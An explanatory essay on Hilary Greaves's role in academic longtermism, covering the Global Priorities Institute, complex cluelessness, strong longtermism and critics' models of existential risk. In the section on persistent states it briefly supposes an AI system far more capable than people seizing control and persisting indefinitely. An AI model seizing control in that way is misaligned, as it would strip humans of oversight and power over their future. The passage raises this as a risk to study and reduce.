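# Hilary Greaves's influence on academic longtermism

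## How did longtermism become an academic subject, and what was Greaves's part in it?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents mean thousands or millions of years, whereas most long-range planning covers only decades. Hilary Greaves, a professor of philosophy at the University of Oxford, helped turn this view into a subject that philosophers debate in journals.

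Greaves contributed to academic longtermism as both a philosopher and an administrator. She described complex cluelessness, in which we have real but conflicting reasons about which act has the better remote effects, and no clear way to weigh them. With her Oxford colleague William MacAskill, she also defended strong longtermism, which holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. She was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre that ran from 2018 to 2025. Her influence is hard to judge largely because the effects of her ideas are hard to separate from the effects of her position.

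### Some vocabulary

An axiological claim ranks options as better or worse, while a deontic claim is about what someone ought to do or may do. An option can be best without being required. For example, many people would deny that a well-paid surgeon has to give away nine tenths of her salary, even if it would be best if she did. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) therefore states its thesis in two forms. Axiological strong longtermism (ASL) holds that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are, and deontic strong longtermism (DSL) holds that they matter most to what we ought to do.

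Both theses concern how good options are "ex ante", that is, given the information available when someone decides. The usual ex ante measure is expected value, the average of an option's possible values, each weighted by one's credence (degree of belief) that it will result. Suppose we expect 10 billion people per century for a million years. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% credence in there being no future people at all only halves the expected number, whereas a 1% credence in a trillion beings per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about 100. Unlikely but enormous futures therefore dominate the average, so disputes about longtermism often become disputes about small probabilities.

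Total utilitarianism, as a theory of value, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. On this view, a happy life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and an extra happy life makes the world better. Greaves and MacAskill use this as a working assumption and then argue that their case holds without it.

### What existed before her

Greaves and MacAskill name two forerunners. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism implies we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Anyone who rejected total utilitarianism could dismiss this conclusion.

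Ten years later, Beckstead argued from broader premises in his Rutgers doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). His first premise was that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, which would make the expected value of the future astronomically great. His second was that some actions open to humanity now have a "not-ridiculously-small" expected effect on the course of that future. He concluded that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development.

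Beckstead also addressed objections that later papers took up again. He argued against the views that "extra" people count for less and that additional flourishing has diminishing value. He conceded that the simplest assumptions behind his thesis lead to fanaticism, which generally means preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good to a near-certain large one. In his version, any non-zero chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He thought denying this conflicted with other principles that seem very obvious, and he offered no solution.

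A good part of the later research programme had therefore been written down by 2013. Greaves and MacAskill say that their joint paper makes the argument more rigorous, derives it from a much broader set of empirical, moral and decision-theoretic views, and offers a novel argument for DSL. Rigour and breadth are matters of degree, and Greaves and MacAskill are assessing their own work. The novelty of the argument about duty is easier to confirm, because Beckstead left the deontic question open. He wrote that words like "important" and "best" in his thesis referred only to good and bad consequences for the world, and he put other moral considerations aside.

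In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Beckstead thanked MacAskill for reading every chapter and Bostrom for early feedback, and did not mention Greaves. MacAskill thus knew the axiological argument in detail well before he and Greaves wrote theirs.

### Who introduced the word

MacAskill proposed the term "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, mostly spoke of "reducing existential risk". That phrase was clumsy, and many listeners took it to mean only extinction. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who was writing a book on existential risk, had started discussing a better term with Joe Carlsmith. Ord's part in those discussions probably explains why accounts of the coinage differ slightly. The Conversation's *Longtermism* credits MacAskill alone, while Radical Philosophy's *The toxic ideology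 of longtermism*, a hostile essay, says Ord and MacAskill started using the word together.

MacAskill's first definition of longtermism was close to what he now calls strong longtermism. He later used "longtermism" on its own for the weaker claim, partly because he expected the public to find that claim attractive and to resist the stronger one. Greaves, whom he consulted, suggested instead defining longtermism as the view that an outcome has the same intrinsic value no matter when it occurs. Someone could accept that view and still think it hopeless to try to improve the far future, so people would have had to debate that separately. MacAskill found her definition too broad and wanted a word that would lead more people to act.

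His wording prevailed, including in Greaves's work. The abstract of the academic volume she later edited defines longtermism almost exactly as he does. So on the name and the popular definition, he influenced her.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) dates its formal founding to early 2018. Greaves was its director from 2017 to 2022, according to her biography on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Essays on Longtermism*. The dates are compatible because GPI released its first research agenda at the end of 2017, before it formally existed. GPI's declared aim was to found "global priorities research" as an academic field, which meant persuading philosophers and economists elsewhere to work on how to do the most good with limited resources.

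Much of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* (2018), the first grant was about £2.4 million over five years, including a supplement added in 2019. It was meant to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the 2013 thesis, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

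By the end of 2018 GPI had hired its first postdoctoral researchers and settled on longtermism as its initial focus. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019), by Greaves and colleagues, organised the institute's questions around the "longtermism paradigm". Greaves and colleagues (2020) described global priorities research as a broad field and said their themes covered only part of it. Choosing longtermism as the focus may be the most consequential thing Greaves did as director, because it determined what a growing group of young philosophers would work on. She did not make the choice alone, and the funder's staff included a leading proponent of longtermism.

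The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) put as much effort into involving outside researchers as into its own papers. In the second year of its summer programme, it hosted 14 early-career researchers for up to about eight weeks each. In 2021, according to its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, 26 took part in a four-week version. Three online workshops between December 2020 and June 2021 drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside the institute. By then GPI had 15 full-time researchers, who produced seven new working papers in the year, and external authors contributed eight more to the series.

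These figures count activity, and in the same update the Global Priorities Institute admitted that it had no agreed quantitative indicators of progress and was using "crude" ones, such as the number of papers published. It also worried about becoming too "ivory-tower" by writing for mainstream academics at the expense of people who decide where charitable money goes.

The range of positions within longtermism is a better sign that it had become an academic subject. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, has a category for longtermism with a short list of key objections. Andreas Mogensen wrote two of the five works on that list, and David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney wrote one each. All three worked at GPI, so the institute that promoted longtermism also employed several of its main critics. This suggests that the institute was open to criticism, but also that the field was small.

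### Succession and closure

Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves and wanted GPI to do more empirical economics and expand into psychology. Vivalt resigned for personal reasons after about two years, and Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, took over as acting director. By then the agenda had broadened to include artificial intelligence and psychology. Vivalt argued that most global priorities research now happened at other universities, and took this as a sign that the field had matured.

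The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, it reviewed its seven years, which included 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, but gave no reason for closing. A lack of money is an obvious possible reason. The grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* total about $17.6 million, with the most recent in October 2023. Vivalt had acknowledged that funding was tighter than before, but she also said that GPI had other funders and that money was not why it ran its student fellowship less often.

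Another guess is that university politics contributed to GPI's closure. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years, its closing statement, quoted in Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, cited "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. GPI made no such complaint, so the same explanation shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

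Some people had already left GPI. Thorstad moved to Vanderbilt University in August 2023, and Jacob Barrett, a political philosopher GPI hired the same autumn as Thorstad, is now there too. Greaves remains a professor at Oxford. Former members of GPI's predoctoral programme in economics went to universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

### *Essays on Longtermism*

*Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), was the largest single product of the GPI years and appeared just as the institute was ending. It contains an introduction and 30 further chapters over 608 pages, and Oxford University Press made it free to read. The project began while Greaves was GPI's director, and by late 2021 the institute had commitments for 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside authors.

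The book covers whether we should accept some version of longtermism, how far anyone can predict or control the far future, which priorities would follow, and how political and legal institutions would change. The case for longtermism begins with Greaves and MacAskill's paper. The book also includes substantial criticism, and Thorstad, one of its three editors, is among the best-known academic critics of longtermism. Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, Stefan Riedener offers reasons to care less about far-future people, and Emma Curran examines what complaints future people could have against us. Other chapters discuss depopulation, animals, ageing and the risk from power-seeking AI. Greaves wrote a second chapter with Tarsney, on "minimal" and "expansive" forms of longtermism.

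One reader from the effective altruism movement, who was sympathetic to longtermism, read the essays as if advising the head of a large longtermist organisation and found a "surprising dearth" of new ideas that would change what such an organisation does. Some chapters restated older arguments, others started from premises the reader did not share, and the rest seemed to have little practical bearing. The reader thought the best explanation was that such books exist to give a young field academic standing.

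The complaint has some force, since GPI itself had worried about losing touch with practitioners. But the test is almost bound to count against the critics. An essay that denies any duty to make the future go best has no chance of passing with someone who takes that duty for granted, and the reader, who had not read the whole book, set several chapters aside for exactly that reason. The complaint is informative about the book's use to funders, but less so about whether the book advanced the philosophical argument.

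### What would count as influence

Four kinds of evidence could connect Greaves to what other people wrote:

- A later writer takes over one of her terms. Thorstad, in a 2021 working paper, directs his criticism at "swamping axiological strong longtermism", which is Greaves and MacAskill's label with a word added.
- A later writer argues from her premises or against them. This is better evidence than a shared label, because labels travel easily without the reasoning behind them.
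- Greaves co-authored the work.
- The author did the work at GPI while she led it.

Co-authorship alone proves little about Greaves's influence, because joint papers rarely record who thought of what. MacAskill brought the word "longtermism" and a close knowledge of Beckstead's thesis to the most important of her joint papers, and he may have influenced Greaves as much as she influenced him.

Employment at GPI is even weaker evidence of Greaves's influence. The institute recruited partly through the effective altruism community, so many of its researchers probably cared about the far future before they met her. Its publication list also includes papers on digital minds, public goods and policymakers' use of evidence that have no visible connection to her arguments. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is on the list too, marked to show that he was on the staff, but only the book's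 text and notes can show whether he used her ideas.

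## What is complex cluelessness, and what have others made of it?

We know very little about most of the consequences of anything we do. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. If every consequence counts, however remote, we almost never have a clue which acts are right. In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2019), Mogensen illustrates the worry with the story of Johann Kühberger, who reportedly said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were boys.

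Several philosophers answered Lenman before Greaves did. In abstracts listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Cluelessness'*, Dale Dorsey (2012) thought the objection no worse for consequentialism than general scepticism is for belief in a real world, and Joanna Burch-Brown (2014) thought statistical theory showed it was too pessimistic. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argued that the cases Lenman worried about are harmless but another kind is not. She also pointed out that the problem isn't only for consequentialists, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

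### Simple cluelessness

Greaves accepts much of Lenman's argument. If someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road, both of them make the rest of their journeys at slightly different times, and so delay or hurry other people. A few seconds' delay can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so some of those people will conceive a different child. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, counts among the effects of helping the old lady.

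Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. Nor can we expect the good and bad effects to actually cancel out. If each effect independently adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. A hundred times as many effects means a total about ten times as large on average, in one direction or the other. We therefore can't be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

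Greaves's solution is to compare expected values instead of actual results. Helping the old lady might lead to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. If we give both possibilities equal credence, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and the foreseeable benefit to the old lady decides the matter. This is simple cluelessness, in which we don't know an act's remote effects, but every possibility on one side has an equally plausible counterpart on the other.

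Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which says that we should give possibilities equal credence when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose we know only that a book's cover is a single colour. Red gets a credence of one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten named colours.

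Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. She argues that some restricted version must be true, because ordinary scientific reasoning depends on it. For example, researchers who interpret a medical trial usually start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before any data come in. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction in general, and she relies on intuition to place the old lady's case within it. The intuition seems fairly safe, since the two stories about the dictator differ only in which act comes first.

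### Complex cluelessness

The mirror images disappear once we have specific reasons to expect one act to have better remote effects than another. Greaves calls a choice between acts A and B complex when it meets three conditions:

- CC1: There are reasons to expect A's unforeseeable effects to be systematically and substantially better than B's.
- CC2: There are also reasons to expect B's to be systematically and substantially better than A's.
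- CC3: It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it near the top for cost-effectiveness. The standard calculation counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But if a net saves a child who lives for another 60 years, the population is larger by one for those years, and the child may have children too. Lower child mortality also affects how many children parents choose to have, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

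Even if the population does grow, people disagree about whether that is good. A larger population might strain resources, or it might produce more inventions. Greaves thinks that the total effect on other people may well be far larger than the benefit to the child, and that we do not know whether this effect is good or bad. She also cites Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health services could weaken pressure on governments to provide their own.

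The principle of indifference does not help here. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are not symmetrical, because they rest on different evidence. And no sensible principle requires a credence of one half in every claim that has inconclusive arguments for and against it.

### Three rules for a clueless donor

On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational donor assigns a credence to each possibility and maximises expected value, so cluelessness poses no special problem. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she also explores the idea that the donor ought to have imprecise credences. A set of probability functions, called a representor, then describes the donor's beliefs. When the evidence favours no single function, the set includes all those that remain reasonable.

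The donor then needs a new rule for choosing, because the functions can disagree. Suppose that on one function donating is better than keeping the money by 50 units, and on another it is worse by 20. Greaves compares three rules:

- The liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function. Neither donating nor keeping the money wins on both functions, so the donor may do either.
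- The restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has higher expected value on any function. Each act loses on one function, so the donor may do neither.
- The supervaluational rule makes an act definitely permissible if no alternative beats it on any function, and definitely impermissible if on every function something beats it. Otherwise its status is indeterminate, as it is for both acts here.

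The first clause of the supervaluational rule in the archived manuscript has "all" where it almost certainly should have "any". With "all", donating would be definitely permissible in this example, but Greaves says the rule leaves such cases indeterminate.

Greaves prefers the supervaluational rule because she wants to explain why these choices feel so uncomfortable. The liberal rule puts the donor in the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starved between two equally good options, and most people in that position would just pick one. The restrictive rule makes every option wrong, so it also gives the donor no reason to agonise over which to pick. Under the supervaluational rule, one of the two acts is required and the other forbidden, but it is indeterminate which is which.

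Greaves may be slightly too critical of the liberal rule, which distinguishes cluelessness from a tie. If two options are exactly equal, adding 5 units to one makes it the only permissible choice. In the donor's case, the same improvement changes the figures to 55 better and 15 worse, but both acts remain permissible. This difference may or may not explain the discomfort.

Greaves ends by doubting how deep the problem goes. Choosing a degree, having children and even giving up caffeine can meet her three conditions, yet most people make such choices without much distress, and someone paralysed by every inconclusive argument would seem unwell. So either would-be donors are making too much of their uncertainty, or her conditions do not explain what bothers them.

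### Objections to charity rankings

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argued that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Greaves had partly anticipated this, saying that readers who rejected her treatment of the simple cases could apply her account of imprecise credences to them as well. Losing the distinction would therefore extend the problem to more choices without solving it for donors. In a 2025 debate book with Ben Bramble, Lenman still criticises utilitarianism's aim of improving the whole universe over cosmic timescales.

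Mogensen's 2021 journal article is the clearest example of work that builds on Greaves's argument. Mogensen called his own arguments "incremental extensions" of hers, and he used them to challenge the charity rankings that effective altruists rely on. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Indirect effects make it hard to choose between the two charities, though the choice looks easy without them.

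Mogensen argues that possible long-term effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations. He cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Saving children from malaria presumably changes that risk slightly, by affecting population, economic growth and technology, but we don't know in which direction. Mogensen concludes that a rational donor's representor should include at least one probability function on which giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.

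He then applies the "maximality rule", which is the same as Greaves's liberal rule. (Mogensen uses "liberal rule" for a stricter test, which requires an act to have the highest expected value on at least one function.) Since neither charity has the higher expected value on every function, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either.

The maximality rule has known flaws. Suppose one bet pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, while a second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, yet the rule can allow someone to refuse both bets, one after the other. Mogensen thinks the alternatives have comparable flaws, so he claims only that we cannot rule maximality out.

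The claim about the representor is the most disputable step. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove our credences must be so spread out, and he appeals to an intuition he considers strong and widely shared. He also doubts projects that aim directly at the far future, because he sees no good evidence that they work. But his argument does not depend on anyone feeling uncomfortable, so Greaves's closing doubt about the psychology of donors does not affect it.

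### Heuristics for everyday choices

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) take up the everyday cases in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. They describe two problems for anyone who thinks long-term effects dominate the value of most options. One is paralysis, because we don't know whether getting up early or sleeping in will be better for the distant future. The other is that trying to work it out would demand far too much of us.

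Their solution is to distinguish substantive rationality, which concerns the act someone chooses, from procedural rationality, which concerns how they choose it. A rule of thumb can be a rational way to decide even if it ignores the effects that matter most. This seems a sensible answer for someone deciding when to get up, but it is less helpful to a foundation with millions to give away, which can afford to investigate and mainly needs to know what it should conclude from the investigation.

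### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

Cluelessness directly threatens strong longtermism, because we can't use far-future effects to judge which option is best if we have no idea what those effects are. When Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism in 2021, they had to answer the problem she had described. They first set simple cluelessness aside, arguing that work on making artificial intelligence safe has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think such work no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

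Greaves and MacAskill then consider unawareness, the problem of possibilities that have never occurred to us. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without ever thinking of the benefits of science. We may be making similar mistakes. They reply that we can add a "catchall" possibility to our calculations that covers everything we haven't thought of. Discovering a new possibility might change our estimates, but so might any new information, and neither prospect makes it irrational to act on what we know now.

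Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary. They respond by working out what someone would have to believe to reject their conclusion. Suppose there will be only 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that risk by 0.001% of its original level. The spending would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. They find this combination of beliefs unreasonable. They also think, though less confidently, that no reasonable representor includes a function with so low a figure.

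This answer does not address the hardest version of the problem. Their figure describes a benefit that is positive but too small, whereas Greaves's 2016 conditions concern cases in which the effects might be substantially good or substantially bad. The comparison could be indeterminate if some function implies that AI safety work does harm, even if every function that gives the work a positive value gives it a large one. The bednet figure also leaves out long-run effects, which caused the whole difficulty in 2016.

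Finally, Greaves and MacAskill consider ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which might seem to favour bednets because their near-term benefits are well measured. They reply that a good altruist would care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in the difference she herself makes.

An action can make your own contribution more ambiguous without making the overall outcome more ambiguous. Suppose you will receive $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. You are offered a second $100 bet, either on black in the same draw or on black from an urn that is half red and half black. Betting on the unknown urn makes your own contribution more ambiguous, but it guarantees you $100 overall. Similarly, funding pandemic preparedness could have very uncertain effects without making humanity's prospects any more uncertain.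 Greaves and MacAskill also think ambiguity aversion is irrational.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) developed this distinction further in *On the desire to make a difference*. They hold that true benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, which is not always equivalent to wanting to make a difference oneself. This is a good answer to donors who want to be sure of their own impact. But it doesn't help with complex cluelessness, because a donor who cares only about making the world better may still not know which act would do so.

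Greaves and MacAskill list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, alongside their cost-effectiveness figures and their reliance on tiny probabilities.

### Bracketing

A natural response to cluelessness is to ignore the effects we are clueless about and act on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a formal theory. It keeps Greaves's model of imprecise credences, although Thorstad and Mogensen had objected that the accompanying choice rules are too permissive.

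Kollin and colleagues illustrate the theory with Mogensen's two charities. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 units, and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 units if the world depletes its resources and gain 50 if it does not. The probability of depletion is 30% if the donor supports Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor supports the malaria charity. Make-A-Wish has an expected value of 6, while the malaria charity's ranges from 15 down to −60, so the comparison is indeterminate. If we set future generations aside, the malaria charity is better, by 10 units to 1.

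It matters how we set people aside. "Bottom-up" bracketing removes each individual for whom we cannot say which option is better, and adds up the value for the rest. This can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit for certain and gives 10 units to either Bob or Carl, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to either Bob or Carl. We know that A and B would benefit different men, but we have no idea which man would benefit from which option. Bottom-up bracketing removes both men and chooses A because it is better for Ann, even though B is certain to produce 20 units in total and A only 11.

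Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer "top-down" bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the overall comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, so B wins. The essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* still defends the bottom-up version as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time could make a series of trades that left her with a worse option than the one she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her choose among whole plans and exclude any that lead to such a loss. She must then sometimes choose against the bracketing ranking at a particular step, and they suspect their rule may mishandle choices about whether to gather more information.

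If bracketing is right, it favours near-term causes, because we are usually less clueless about people alive now than about people in the far future. Kollin and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill's confidence about AI safety is unjustified, because we may know that extinction would be bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. Drawing on a 2025 paper by Friederich, they note that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

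These examples bear on whether the work does good or harm, which the 0.001 figure left open. They show that harm is possible, but not that it is likely enough to cancel out the benefits on any reasonable view. Both sides still rely on judgement to decide how much imprecision is reasonable.

### The argument from unawareness

Kollin and colleagues also reject the catchall reply. They argue that there is no principled way to decide how probable "everything we haven't thought of" is, so including it should make our credences more imprecise. In a separate series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, argues that our understanding of long-run consequences is too coarse for us to compare our options, and that this leaves impartial altruism without practical guidance.

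In 2026 a competition invited people to attack this argument. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* lists premises that entrants could challenge, including the claim that we shouldn't always force ourselves to form a best guess about which of two actions is better. In *The Learning Trap*, one entrant, dan.pandori (2026), used simulated agents to examine the reply that people who act on their best guesses do better than those who treat their options as incomparable. That reply is close to the orthodox Bayesian position that Greaves left open in 2016, on which a donor settles on some credence and then chooses.

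## What does axiological strong longtermism claim, and how have researchers around Greaves tested it?

Someone who settles on credences, as orthodox Bayesians recommend, can then ask whether far-future effects really dominate the comparison between her options. According to axiological strong longtermism (ASL), they do in the decisions that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill give the thesis two clauses, which they apply only to "the most important decision situations facing agents today":

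- (i) Any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- (ii) Any option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now. They count a benefit as an improvement over wasting the money or time. The decisions they consider are which causes a society or philanthropist should fund and which career someone should choose.

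They derive both clauses from a simpler condition, the benefit ratio. It holds when the greatest far-future benefit available without net near-term harm is many times the greatest near-term benefit available. If the first benefit is 100 units and the second is 1, the best option overall is worth at least 100, so any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of those 90 units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future, which establishes clause (ii).

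Clause (i) also follows, as long as no option does far more for the future by harming people now. An option with a far-future benefit of 1,000 and a near-term harm of 950 would be worth only 50 overall, but every other option would be much worse than it for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill exclude such options and think this doesn't weaken their argument.

### How the wording changed

Greaves and MacAskill stated the thesis more boldly in their 2019 draft, where they applied it to "a wide class of decision situations". They wrote that we can often "simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, which act as little more than tie-breakers. They dropped this language from their 2021 definition and stressed that ASL is only a comparison. Near-term benefits can be large, but according to ASL the available far-future benefits are many times larger.

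This is partly a change of tone, because clause (i) still implies that we can find the near-best options by first looking only at the far future. But the claim's scope also shrank. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill argued that strong longtermism probably also holds for various decisions that don't compare causes. In 2021 they called a much wider scope possible "but far from obvious". However, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a shorter 2021 version of the case by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, still refers to "many situations".

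The main claims seem to have changed little in the 2025 chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, which argues for both the axiological and the deontic thesis. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) quote the chapter's short definition from the then-forthcoming version, and its wording matches the 2021 version.

### Washing out and persistent states

ASL would be false if nobody could predictably affect the far future. One version of this worry, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, is that the expected difference between two acts shrinks so quickly over time that near-term effects usually decide which is better. They accept this for some choices but look for exceptions in persistent states, which are conditions of the world that would probably last an extremely long time once entered. If the world may soon settle into either a good persistent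 state or a bad one, and we can change the odds, the expected effect of doing so won't wash out.

Human extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. The other example is artificial intelligence (AI). A system far more capable than people might seize control, or an authoritarian leader might use one to dominate the world and then hand power to an AI successor with the same goals. Since software can copy itself indefinitely, such a regime could last as long as civilisation does.

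Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century that is as bad as extinction. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If we expect 10<sup>24</sup> future people, that is worth 10<sup>19</sup> lives, or 10<sup>12</sup> lives per $100. Bednets save a life for about $4,000. These are their 2021 estimates of lives saved per $100, for three views of how many people to expect:

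| Spending | 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The lowest estimate is 10 billion people per century for a million years, with no chance of space settlement or conscious digital beings. Only AI work beats bednets on that estimate. This is awkward because asteroid detection has the firmest evidence, while Greaves and MacAskill concede there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI safety. Their 0.1% is cautious compared with a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5%, but the effect they assign to the $1 billion is their own judgement.

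The result also depends on how little the world was spending on long-term projects. In 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on that risk. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument, and they are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the best long-term projects already received 10% of world GDP.

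### Tarsney's models

Persistent states may not last long enough to support longtermism. If we prevent a catastrophe this century but a war wipes out humanity 5,000 years later, our success makes no difference after that point. The same is true if humanity dies out but another intelligent species eventually replaces it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney models such "nullifying events" to see how rare they must be for longtermism to hold.

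He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is on public health in poor countries, which he expects to produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is on reducing existential risk. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the second is

p × v × ∫ e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

where p is the increase in the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years, v is the value of civilisation per year after that, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The term e<sup>−rt</sup> is the probability that no such event has happened by time t, so r works like a discount rate. Over a very long period the integral is about 1/r, and the whole expression is about pv/r.

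Tarsney deliberately chooses a value of p that is unfavorable to longtermism. He supposes that all of humanity, working only on this for 1,000 years, could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point, and he credits $1 million with a proportional share of that gain. This makes p 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. If v is 6 billion healthy years per year, existential risk work has the higher expected value only if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 80 million years. Tarsney regards this as an extremely demanding condition.

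In his other model, humanity settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume of space within reach grows with the cube of time, so the value at stake grows very quickly. Existential risk work is then the better option if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years, which he finds plausible but not obvious.

These thresholds are sensitive to p. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in 10 billion, and civilisation around the Sun became 100 times as valuable as today, existential risk work would be the better option even with a nullifying event about every 170 years. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate amounts to a reduction of one in 100 million per $1 million, which is 100 times larger.

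Nobody knows the true value of r, and averaging over its possible values greatly strengthens the case for longtermism. In the star-settling model, if r is one in 10 billion per year, existential risk work is about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> times as valuable as public health. Even a one-in-a-billion credence in so low a rate would therefore make existential risk work 40 billion times as valuable in expectation. Tarsney concludes that the case looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

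### Thorstad on existential risk

Many longtermists think existential risk is alarmingly high and treat this as a reason to work on reducing it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that high risk instead tends to make this work less valuable.

He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity then lasts 1/r centuries on average, so surviving this century secures a future worth v/r. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, we raise our chance of surviving it by f × r. The gain is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels out.

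For example, halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, because it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk is worth the same, because it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries.

Pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it even more if we assume that later centuries will be better. If value grows with the square of time, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20%.

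Longtermists can reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which risk will fall to a very low level. Suppose risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. But this reply requires the danger to pass soon, because if it lasts for 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only about 0.4 centuries. Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support.

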